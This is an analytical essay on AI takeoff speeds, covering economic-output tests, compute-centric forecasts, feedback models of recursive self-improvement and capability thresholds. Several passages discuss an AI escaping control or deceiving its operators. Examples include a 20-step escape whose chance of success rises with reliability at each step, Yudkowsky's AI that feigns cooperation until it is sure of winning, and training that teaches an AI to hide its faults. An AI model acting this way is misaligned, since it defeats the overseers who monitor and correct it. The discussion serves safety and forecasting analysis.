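A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI can fully substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as people do, because the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output, which also grew a little. Total output therefore more than doubled in those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow.

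The result changes if AI output grows faster. The table below extends the example to other AI growth rates, with human output growing by 3% a year.

| Yearly multiplication of AI output | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the four years before | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 194% | 3.1 times | Slow |
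| 3 times | 97% | 2.2 times | Slow |
| 4 times | 49% | 1.7 times | Fast |
| 10 times | 12% | 1.3 times | Fast |

AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in every row, so the test measures speed rather than smoothness. A takeoff with no jumps could still count as fast.

In late 2026, world economic growth is still far below the level that would decide the test. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite the writer Derek Thompson's observation that GDP growth has so far been average and that employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

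If growth rose to 19% at the start of 2027 and stayed there, the four-year doubling would not be complete until the end of 2030. It would finish sooner only if growth were faster. People who expect superintelligence before 2030, and expect it to double output within a year, are probably predicting a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, even if they think takeoff has already begun and call it slow because capabilities have risen smoothly.

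### Why output may be the wrong thing to watch

Kokotajlo argues that economic output is a poor guide even to the things Christiano cares about. He thinks the most important moment is the point of no return, after which people can no longer avert a bad outcome, even if it has not happened yet. Some AI capabilities would accelerate economic growth after a delay. Other capabilities might bring about a point of no return after a different delay, and there is no strong reason to expect the two to happen at the same time.

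He gives several ways in which the point of no return could come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could direct a political faction. Designing new products and building factories takes years, while power can change hands faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI that wanted to keep its freedom might only have to persuade officials that the existing safeguards work, and plenty of respected people might already be telling them so.

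Kokotajlo's main historical parallel is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. By then it had long been fairly clear which part of the world would dominate the others. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and one could choose others.

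He would rather judge a takeoff by what the world is like shortly before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures have given warning, the AI systems in use are varied, many people are worried, and several projects are near the frontier. He also asks how strange the world has become. Output can mislead about these conditions in both directions. If new technology takes years to spread, there could be many warnings and widespread alarm while growth is still 3%. Or a government could build an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought and quickly lose control of it. Output might then rise slowly enough to pass Christiano's test, even though the decisive events were sudden.

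Yudkowsky's forecast that growth will stay ordinary until the very end supports the same conclusion. He thinks an AI would break the trend only when it could get around regulators and every other obstacle at once, for example by building its own molecular machinery.

These objections seriously weaken the case for using output as a measure, but they do less to weaken the idea that decisions will be spread out. Decisions will be spread out only if weaker AI gives people important things to decide, and a cyberattack or election scandal involving it could do that while hardly affecting output. A narrower version of the second premise could therefore still be true, though it would be false if weaker systems changed little outside the companies that build them.

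### Small failures before large ones

In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that gradual change should help with safety. People would be more likely to do useful work in advance and to have institutions in place. If advanced AI were already running throughout the economy and politics, fundamental safety problems should have shown up in failures too small to destroy the world. He admits that people can foresee a problem and still handle it badly, as with climate change, but he thinks they are much better off with gradual change than if they woke up one day to a completely different climate.

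*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that a slow takeoff would offer many opportunities to affect the outcome, but that nobody in particular would control it, because it would depend on the usual political and economic competition. Influence would be spread over many people as well as over time, so even someone who acted at the best moment might make little difference alone.

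Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the type of takeoff also determines what safety researchers should do in the meantime. In his view, if takeoff is sudden, the danger will never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who already worry about catastrophe will do most of the research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). They can treat alignment as a technical problem.

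In a slow takeoff, ordinary products run into many of the same problems first, and companies assign many people to work on them. Today's safety researchers are then collaborating with a larger group of future researchers, who may not be cautious enough. The most useful work today is whatever that group will neglect. Shlegeris gives the example of using existing AI models to help judge the answers of new ones. Companies will obviously do this in some simple form, so researchers add more by finding where the method fails.

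If Shlegeris is right, a slow takeoff moves some leverage from the present to later years, when far more people will be working on the problem. Critics of his argument gave several reasons to think that less of it moves than he suggests:

- **Hidden problems.** Companies fix what their customers notice. If users dislike a news feed that chases clicks, the company can change it, but nobody asks for a fix to a harm that nobody has traced to the feed. Training an AI until people stop complaining may therefore teach it to hide its faults. In reply, a defender of Shlegeris's view expected the public to notice that widely used systems were slightly misaligned, and small catastrophes to make the danger more obvious.
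- **Narrow fixes.** Engineers might give a self-driving car a thousand separate patches that make it behave well, none of which would help with AGI.
- **Research that can't be hurried.** Extra staff may not shorten work that depends on one result following another. If the necessary research takes eleven years and takeoff lasts ten, people who wait for takeoff before they start will finish too late.

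Yudkowsky also doubts that people would recognise early failures. If a model learned to avoid some of the actions its operators label as bad, the operators would probably be pleased, although the model might only have learned what they can detect. He does not expect governments to respond well to clear warnings either. He says that Covid came in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed.

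Early correction seems most plausible for faults that annoy or harm users in ways they can see, and much less plausible for faults that appear only in systems capable of hiding them. Even if capability rises smoothly, the dangerous faults may not be visible.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the important decisions to be spread out, but for almost the opposite reason. Christiano thinks weaker AI will transform the world early, while Narayanan and Kapoor think even very capable AI will transform it slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that the large economic and social effects will take decades.

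They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limits. First, researchers improve AI methods, which makes models more capable. Developers then turn those capabilities into products, early users learn how to work with them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan illustrates the last stage with factories in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote he gave at a machine learning conference. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else, and the results were disappointing. They took 40 years to work out that they could put power wherever they needed it and reorganise the whole factory around the assembly line. Narayanan thinks this last stage has not really started for AI, even in software engineering.

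Narayanan and Kapoor make their clearest argument against a crunch time in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when developers create it, and that the long chain of steps between development and deployment gives individuals, companies and governments "many points of leverage". They therefore worry less about how fast capabilities improve. As evidence of slow adoption, they report that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's reasoning models, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

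Ajeya Cotra challenged this view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published exchange with Narayanan. They disagree first about how AI systems will learn. Narayanan thinks they will often have to learn from mistakes inside real organisations, which is slow because the mistakes have serious consequences and few people want to be test subjects. Cotra asks whether training on games, code and simulations might transfer to messier work. Narayanan agrees that such transfer would count strongly against his speed limit, and says he would be convinced by an AI that learned almost entirely in a laboratory to do something like plan a wedding.

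Cotra worries mainly that companies will use AI almost exclusively to speed up research towards superintelligence. The outside world would see few effects until late in the process and then many at once, perhaps after only a few years. She also points out that Narayanan is asking when AI will have spread everywhere, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms, while she is asking when the first explosive consequence will happen somewhere. People with harmful aims will not wait for cautious institutions.

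They agree about what would help settle the matter. Narayanan would substantially change his views if records from inside AI companies showed staff rapidly handing over broad responsibilities to AI systems, such as leading teams or spending significant sums. He supports rules that would make such information public. He also regards continuity as partly a choice. Regular testing can replace one shock with a series of smaller warnings, and society can build defences if it faces weak versions of a threat first.

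Narayanan largely kept to this position in 2026. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still expected the changes to take "decades, not months or years". But he and Kapoor also acknowledge limits to the argument. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their case about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can keep up, and they think restricting access to a dangerous capability would gain at most a few months.

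The other limit is AI that improves itself. In the July keynote, Narayanan says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September, after Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated its own research, he wrote that he did not expect a sudden change even if AI came to do every research task that people can specify, because people would still have to do the essential work between those tasks. This need for human work also keeps people in control. Self-improvement that runs entirely without people could remove that need, and he suggests that governments regulate such self-improvement directly.

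*AI as Normal Technology* makes a good case that hospitals, schools and courts will make their decisions about AI over many years. It says less about decisions inside a few AI companies, where adoption is quick and the users are also the developers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, adds that AI's impacts may be gradual only at first.

### Danger without a decisive moment

Spreading decisions over many years would not necessarily make them safer. In 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity could lose control without any sudden takeover.

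"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, that dependence weakens. A state that raises most of its money from AI companies' profits, for instance, has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer taxes. Losses of human influence in one area can also lead to losses in others, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law. People could eventually lose their influence permanently, even if no AI deceives anyone or seizes power.

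In a 2025 exchange with Narayanan, Cotra describes a similar process. Companies that take strategic advice from AI might outcompete those that don't, until human chief executives keep the title but have to let AI make the decisions. Narayanan replies that "we're definitely headed for that world", but he is not sure that it is a safety risk. He compares running a company without AI in that world to running one today without the internet.

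In this scenario, each decision to hand over a little more control to AI may seem sensible to the person making it. There is no crunch time, because people's ability to change course fades gradually, so someone who saved their effort for an obvious crisis might find that none came. People would probably have the most influence early on, while institutions still depend on them.

### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

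The case against a crunch time relies on a gradual approach to AGI, but what happens afterwards matters too. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two hypotheses that people often treat as one. Under "sudden emergence", AI systems have little consequence until a jump produces extremely capable ones. Under an "explosive aftermath", capabilities change extremely quickly once AGI exists. A wiki article, *Sudden emergence*, describes the first as a discontinuity in reaching AGI rather than one that follows it, and notes that people who talk about a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean.

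Continuous progress rules out sudden emergence, but growth could still become explosive afterwards, because the growth rate could itself rise smoothly and quickly. The four premises mostly describe an order of events, in which weaker systems come before stronger ones and small failures before large ones. They don't establish how much time passes in between. Christiano's estimate of years and Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades are additional claims, which they support with evidence about economic growth and the spread of technology.

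The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that AI will take a long time to go from having visible effects to being beyond human control, compared with the time people need to notice problems and act on them. A legislature that takes eighteen months to pass a law could respond to four successive failures during a six-year takeoff. If the same events happened in the same order within one year, the legislature could not finish responding to the first failure before the takeoff ended.

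## How quickly smooth growth can cross the critical range

The length of takeoff depends on how much AI has to improve between its first visible effects and the point where people lose control of it, and on how fast it improves.

### Growth with and without feedback

Suppose AI capability grows exponentially at a rate g. The time it takes to rise from level A to level B is

time = ln(B/A) / g

If capability multiplies by 12 every year, g is ln 12, or about 2.5, and a 10,000-fold improvement takes 3.7 years. If it multiplies by 2.5 every year, the same improvement takes ten years. On each curve, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so any reason to single out a period would have to come from what AI can do at particular levels of capability.

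AI that helps with AI research changes the shape of the curve. A simple equation for this is

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

where A is capability, k sets the overall pace and e is the strength of the feedback (not the base of natural logarithms). The growth rate is kA^e, so it rises as A rises if e is positive. Each time A doubles, the growth rate goes up by a factor of 2^e, and the next doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the last. If e is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If e is negative, each doubling takes longer than the one before, because progress gets harder faster than AI gets better at helping.

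Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, which corresponds to an e of about 0.32. The first five doublings take 40 months, the next five take 13, and the five after that take four. The table compares this with other rates of change.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Months for doublings 1 to 5 | Months for doublings 6 to 10 | Months for doublings 11 to 15 |
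|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 73 | 118 | 190 |
| Same length | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10% shorter | 49 | 29 | 17 |
| 20% shorter | 40 | 13 | 4 |
| 30% shorter | 33 | 6 | 1 |

None of these curves contains a jump. Taken literally, the curve in which each doubling takes 20% less time than the last goes to infinity after 60 months, though real systems would reach physical limits before then.

If a law took eighteen months to pass and legislators began work on it at the start of that curve, capability would double less than twice before it passed. If they began in month 40, capability would double about eleven times, growing roughly 2,000-fold.

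Feedback can also concentrate leverage, as measured by the shortest interval that contains half of it. If each of the first ten doublings carried the same leverage, half of the total would fall in the last 13 of 54 months. Without feedback, half of the leverage would be spread over half of the time. Assuming equal leverage per doubling favors concentration, though, because people have less time to influence anything during a doubling that lasts six weeks.

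### Davidson's compute-centric model

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on a smooth takeoff is Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, a research and grant-making organisation. He asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised doing so.

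Davidson measures AI development by effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

All three refer to the largest training run. If better algorithms let developers get the same result with a tenth of the computing operations, each operation counts as ten.

He then estimates the gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all jobs than one that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000, but he considers anything from about 10 to 100,000,000 plausible. Astral Codex Ten goes through some of the evidence for this number, which is weak. If a person of low ability could do 20% of jobs, the gap might be less than tenfold, judging by differences in human brain size. On the other hand, GPT-4 used about a hundred times as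 much effective compute as GPT-3, and the improvement looked smaller than going from 20% of jobs to all of them.

Davidson estimates the speed of crossing in several stages, which gave quite different answers.

| Stage of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple projection of human investment, without help from AI | 8 |
| More careful treatment of investment and its bottlenecks | 12 |
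| AI also speeds up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Median when the uncertain inputs vary | 3 |

Feedback makes the largest difference, cutting the estimate from twelve years to five. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on software and chips. It also raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs. The final drop to three years comes partly from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. Also, if AGI is easy to build, the gap can't be very large, and developers can cross much of it by using a bigger share of the world's chips.

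Astral Codex Ten quotes a calculation that shows why the last stretch could be so quick. If 20,000 researchers now need two years to double the quality of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If the work is a hundred times harder by the time AGI exists, a doubling would then take four million. But training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a tenth of the chips that trained the first AGI might run 100 million copies. If the copies can all work in parallel, the first doubling would take about a month at most.

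The copies may not be able to work in parallel if research steps have to follow one another, and some tasks may have to wait for people, training runs or new chip factories. Davidson includes both problems in his model. Astral Codex Ten reports that, in tests of the interactive version, only rather extreme values of either parameter prevented an explosion in research. The model's preset "conservative" settings also prevented it, with those two parameters at their normal values.

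Davidson's simulations all assume that capability improves continuously with research effort, but their results vary widely. A tenth of them took less than about ten months to go from 20% to 100%, and another tenth took more than twelve years. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last under a year even without any discontinuity, and about a 60% chance that it would last under five years.

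His estimate also depends on which tasks one counts. For AI research tasks alone, the median time from 20% to 100% is 4.3 years instead of 2.9, because AI would probably reach the 20% mark earlier in that field, before much of the acceleration has happened.

All these figures are about what AI could do, and Davidson expects actual use to take longer. If AI is safe, he thinks it would take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, because of ordinary delays, opposition from workers and caution about handing over decisions. He and Narayanan therefore disagree less than their figures suggest.

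Davidson's model leaves out some things that would lengthen the crossing, such as delays in training and deployment and possible data shortages. It also can't predict when AI would gain the abilities that matter most for loss of control, such as skill at deception. The model stops short of the most powerful systems, and Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year.

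### The 2025 update and its dates

The 2025 update of Davidson's model raised the growth rate of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, because Epoch AI's data implied that computing power was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The update also estimated that AI could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024. In Davidson's model, that implies AGI needs about 10,000 times less effective compute than he had assumed.

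With these changes, full automation of the economy arrives around 2028 in the central scenario and around 2030 on average, instead of around 2040. Crunch time, in the update's sense of the period from society's wake-up to full automation, lasts two to three years instead of four. So inputs that grow about five times as fast bring full automation forward by about a decade but shorten crunch time by only a year or two, partly because much of the faster growth happens before crunch time begins.

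In the central scenario, AI gains more in the two years around full automation than in the decade before them, and about three-quarters of that two-year gain comes in the year after full automation. Crunch time in the update's sense therefore ends just as growth becomes fastest. The following year also belongs in crunch time if people still control the systems doing the research, because they will have several very important choices to make in a short time. Otherwise, their leverage will already have fallen.

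Some of the update's dates can be checked by late 2026. In the central scenario, AI can do about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. Nobody measures progress in exactly these terms, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the closest evidence. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview.

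Davidson thought that automating 20% of AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by a factor of about 1.8. If the surveys are accurate, actual progress matches the central scenario or is even ahead of it. But people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and a programmer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily make research go twice as fast.

The central scenario also projected that frontier companies' revenue would grow three- to tenfold in 2025 and that certain industries would see mass layoffs attributed to AI in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite typical revenue growth of around threefold a year, the bottom of that range, though Anthropic grew faster. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. There could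 still be heavy job losses in a few industries, but the survey gives little sign of the wider upheaval forecast in the update.

The update's aggressive scenario, in which AI could automate every task by the end of 2026, is almost certainly wrong. Its conservative scenario, with no significant speed-up of AI research until the early 2030s, looks too slow if the productivity surveys are even roughly right. The central scenario fits the evidence so far, but its most important part is still in the future. In that scenario, the overall pace of progress hardly changes until 2028, when AI can do more than 80% of AI research. The straight line in Epoch's index since 2024 is what one would expect at this stage, but one would also expect it if the feedback never became strong.

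### A software intelligence explosion

People who doubt that AI progress could become explosive often point to hardware, because chip factories take years to build. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if the amount of hardware stayed fixed and AI took over all research on AI software. The explosion they describe requires only ordinary improvements that make the next improvements come sooner, not a discontinuous jump in capability.

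They explain this with a simple example. One AGI writes one research paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AGIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. If instead each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within eight months.

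Progress accelerates if each doubling requires less than twice as much work as the last, and slows if it requires more. Eth and Davidson express this with r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, so the threshold for acceleration is an r of 1. Once AI does all the research, e in the earlier equation equals 1 − 1/r. The example in which each doubling takes 20% less time than the last corresponds to an r of about 1.5.

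The next table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take for different values of r. It assumes that r is constant and, following Eth and Davidson's illustration, that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 times | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.5 years |
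| 0.9 | 1.08 times | 14 months |
| 1 | Same | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |

The threshold at 1 is therefore less sharp in practice than in theory. An r of 0.9 eventually leads to stagnation, but it still allows a thousandfold improvement in just over a year. Even with an r of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to the present yearly gain from software, hardware and spending combined. The 30-fold improvement would come when AI could already do all AI research.

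Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for four other kinds of algorithm range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a classic type of logic problem. Most of these estimates measure efficiency alone, and Eth and Davidson think that counting better capabilities and improvements made after training could raise r considerably. Their overall guess is about 1 to 4.

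These figures come from a period when the computing power researchers need to test their ideas grew every year, which would not happen with fixed hardware. Some past discoveries may also have been easy because each new scale of hardware made new simple improvements possible, and these would run out if hardware stopped growing.

Eth and Davidson answer that experiments need less computing power as algorithms become more efficient, and that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers might also design better experiments and stop failed ones sooner. But if the useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models, efficiency gains won't help as much. Taking these points into account, Eth and Davidson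 cut their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2.

That range runs from the first row of the table to the last. If Eth and Davidson are right about the uncertainty, we can't tell from the historical data whether a thousandfold improvement would take three months or the rest of the century. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows progress.

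Training time is another possible limit, since the largest training runs take months. If every run after full automation takes two months, AI can't improve faster than that schedule allows unless developers find ways to improve systems without retraining them. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, an unlimited number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each takes 25% less, they would fit into eight. But developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, which leaves less for making AI more capable. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the period from full automation to superintelligence one to three times as long. This could extend a window of a few months to about a year, but probably not to a decade.

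### How strong the feedback is in late 2026

Eth and Davidson's condition applies once AI does all the research. At present, people do much of it, so an improvement in AI adds less to total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, derive a condition that covers this case as well. They call progress a "self-sustaining acceleration" if its rate would keep rising even with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

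1. **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and it plays the same part as r.
2. **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which research effort grows when AI capability rises by 1%.
3. **The effect of algorithms on capability.** This is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

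They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use about 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The product is greater than 1 only if each point on Epoch's index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from the productivity gains AI engineers report that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents came out. By this calculation, the feedback is about 60% as strong as it would need to be, though it seems to be getting stronger.

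An effect of 9% per point is still large. At 14 points a year, it compounds to more than a threefold gain in research productivity each year. Reaching the threshold would take a gain of about sevenfold. Progress can therefore be very fast, with AI contributing a good deal, and still slow down if companies stop adding staff and chips.

The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite another study in which algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the current estimate already exceeds. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much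 faster than threefold a year. If it were growing fivefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the threshold would be more than 22%.

Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They think the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress, and they don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

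Direct tests of AI as a researcher have produced less impressive results than the surveys. The Decoder describes a METR experiment based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

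This may be because the contestants had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Many observers think such agents can so far reach only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a new agent could quickly produce impressive results on an untouched problem but very little on one that people had worked on for years.

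Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the whole field, which they call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process a hundred times cheaper, the total cost would fall by just under half. Progress would accelerate for a while, then stall until AI became useful for the other process too. Several such spurts would produce several short periods, each with many important decisions, rather than a single crunch time.

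The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at work whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, without improving as quickly at running a business or conducting diplomacy. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would follow soon after AI research is automated. The difference matters for crunch time because the feedback requires only the narrow skills, while many of the most dangerous uses of AI probably require broader ones. But easily checked work includes much of mathematics and programming, so even a narrow acceleration could have serious effects.

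### What separates months from years

The size of the gap, the initial pace and the strength of the feedback determine how long a smooth takeoff lasts in these models. Doubling the initial pace halves all the times in the table for r. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number" for AI progress, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether improvements amplify one another. So the current speed of AI progress is a poor guide to whether it will accelerate.

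Stronger feedback also makes the size of the gap matter less. With an r of 2 and a first doubling of one month, ten doublings take 3.3 months and twenty take 3.4, so a gap a thousand times larger would add only a few days. With an r of 0.7, ten doublings take four and a half years and twenty take about 91 years. If people agree that feedback will be strong, their disagreement about how far AGI is from superintelligence may therefore hardly affect how long they should expect the window to last.

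The time it takes to cross the critical range thus depends most on the net strength of the feedback once AI does most AI research, meaning how much each improvement adds to research effort compared with how much harder it makes the next improvement. If this stays well above the threshold throughout the range, the crossing will take months; if it stays well below, it will probably take many years, unless rapid growth in computing power carries AI across sooner. At Epoch's 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute, Davidson's 10,000-fold gap would take less than four years to cross without any help from AI. If shortages of electricity or money slowed growth to threefold a year, it would take more than eight.

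## Thresholds and irreversible steps within smooth progress

Even if AI takes a decade to cross the critical range, a short decisive period could still fall within that decade. A technology's effects can change sharply at one level of capability even while the capability rises smoothly, and some of those effects may be irreversible.

### Payoff thresholds

AI Impacts calls such a level a payoff threshold and illustrates it with boats, which may improve gradually until one can reach the next island. Suppose the island is 100 kilometres away and the range of the best boat grows by 5% a year. A boat with a range of 96 kilometres is no more useful for settling the island than one with a range of 50. A year later the range is just over 100 kilometres and people can move there, even though boats improved at the usual rate that year. An AI system's ability to take over the world might depend on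 its general skill in a similar way.

AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds often produce sudden gains. Suppose guns were a hundred times more useful if their bullets travelled just over 500 metres per second instead of just under, and today's bullets travel at 100. Manufacturers could charge a hundred times more for a gun that passed the threshold, so they would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times more to make one. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and neither side would see a huge jump in value. Bullet speed might still jump because of the extra effort.

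AI Impacts describes this reply as theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The reply works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is and can profit from crossing it. It also covers only the gun's value to the people who make and buy it. Even if the reply is correct about markets, the consequences for everyone else, including anyone the gun is used against, could change abruptly.

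A related argument is that AI could become far more valuable when it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. AI Impacts replies that people vary widely in skill, and that a machine's advantage over any one person varies from task to task. Employers can therefore hand over one task at a time, unless they have to choose between a person and a machine for the whole job. This is a good reason to expect gradual effects on employment, but it may not apply to contests in which one side wins everything.

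### Thresholds that nobody is paid to approach

The gun example doesn't transfer easily to an AI's ability to escape human control. No customer wants to buy that ability, so no company has a commercial reason to develop it in small steps. AI Impacts limits its claim that large jumps are rare to measures that someone is trying to improve. Its example of an excluded measure is the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which could jump if one rich person took an interest.

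Companies pay for many of the skills an AI would need to escape, such as programming, finding security flaws and carrying out long plans. These skills may improve smoothly while the chance of combining them successfully rises steeply. Suppose an escape takes 20 steps and an AI has to succeed at every one. If it has an 80% chance at each step, its overall chance is about 1%. That rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. An improvement from 80% to 95% would look modest on a benchmark, yet it makes a successful escape about 30 times more likely. Real steps would not be independent, and an AI might be able to retry some of them, but success at long tasks generally depends on reliability in this way.

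An AI's behaviour could also change more abruptly than its abilities. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, since they might notice the other 5%, but one that was very confident of hiding everything would have good reason to act. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point with a hostile AI that can lie and whose intelligence doubles every six months. If it needed to be four times as capable to be sure of winning, its best plan would be to appear cooperative to its operators for a year.

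Both examples assume an AI whose long-term goals conflict with those of its operators, and such an AI may never exist. They also leave out efforts to stop it. Companies and governments pay for computer security and monitoring, and as these improve, an AI needs more skill to get past them. The threshold can therefore rise, and if defences improve as fast as AI does, AI may never reach it. Developers can also test under controlled conditions whether an AI is able to escape.

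This is a version of AI Impacts' reply that works through defence instead of profit. It is probably weaker than the original, because a company that prevents a worldwide catastrophe gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Companies would therefore probably spend much less on this threshold than is warranted, unless governments make them spend more.

### A decisive lead without a jump

What matters may be how far one actor is ahead of the others, instead of how capable its AI is in absolute terms. A sudden jump is the most obvious source of a decisive strategic advantage, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a smooth takeoff could produce one too. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and reasoned as follows:

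1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.
3. The leading AI project could build up such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others publish. It wouldn't have to discover more than the rest of the world combined.
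4. Leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union still needed another four years to build a bomb.
5. Investors, parent companies or governments could support the project for several years without much income from sales.

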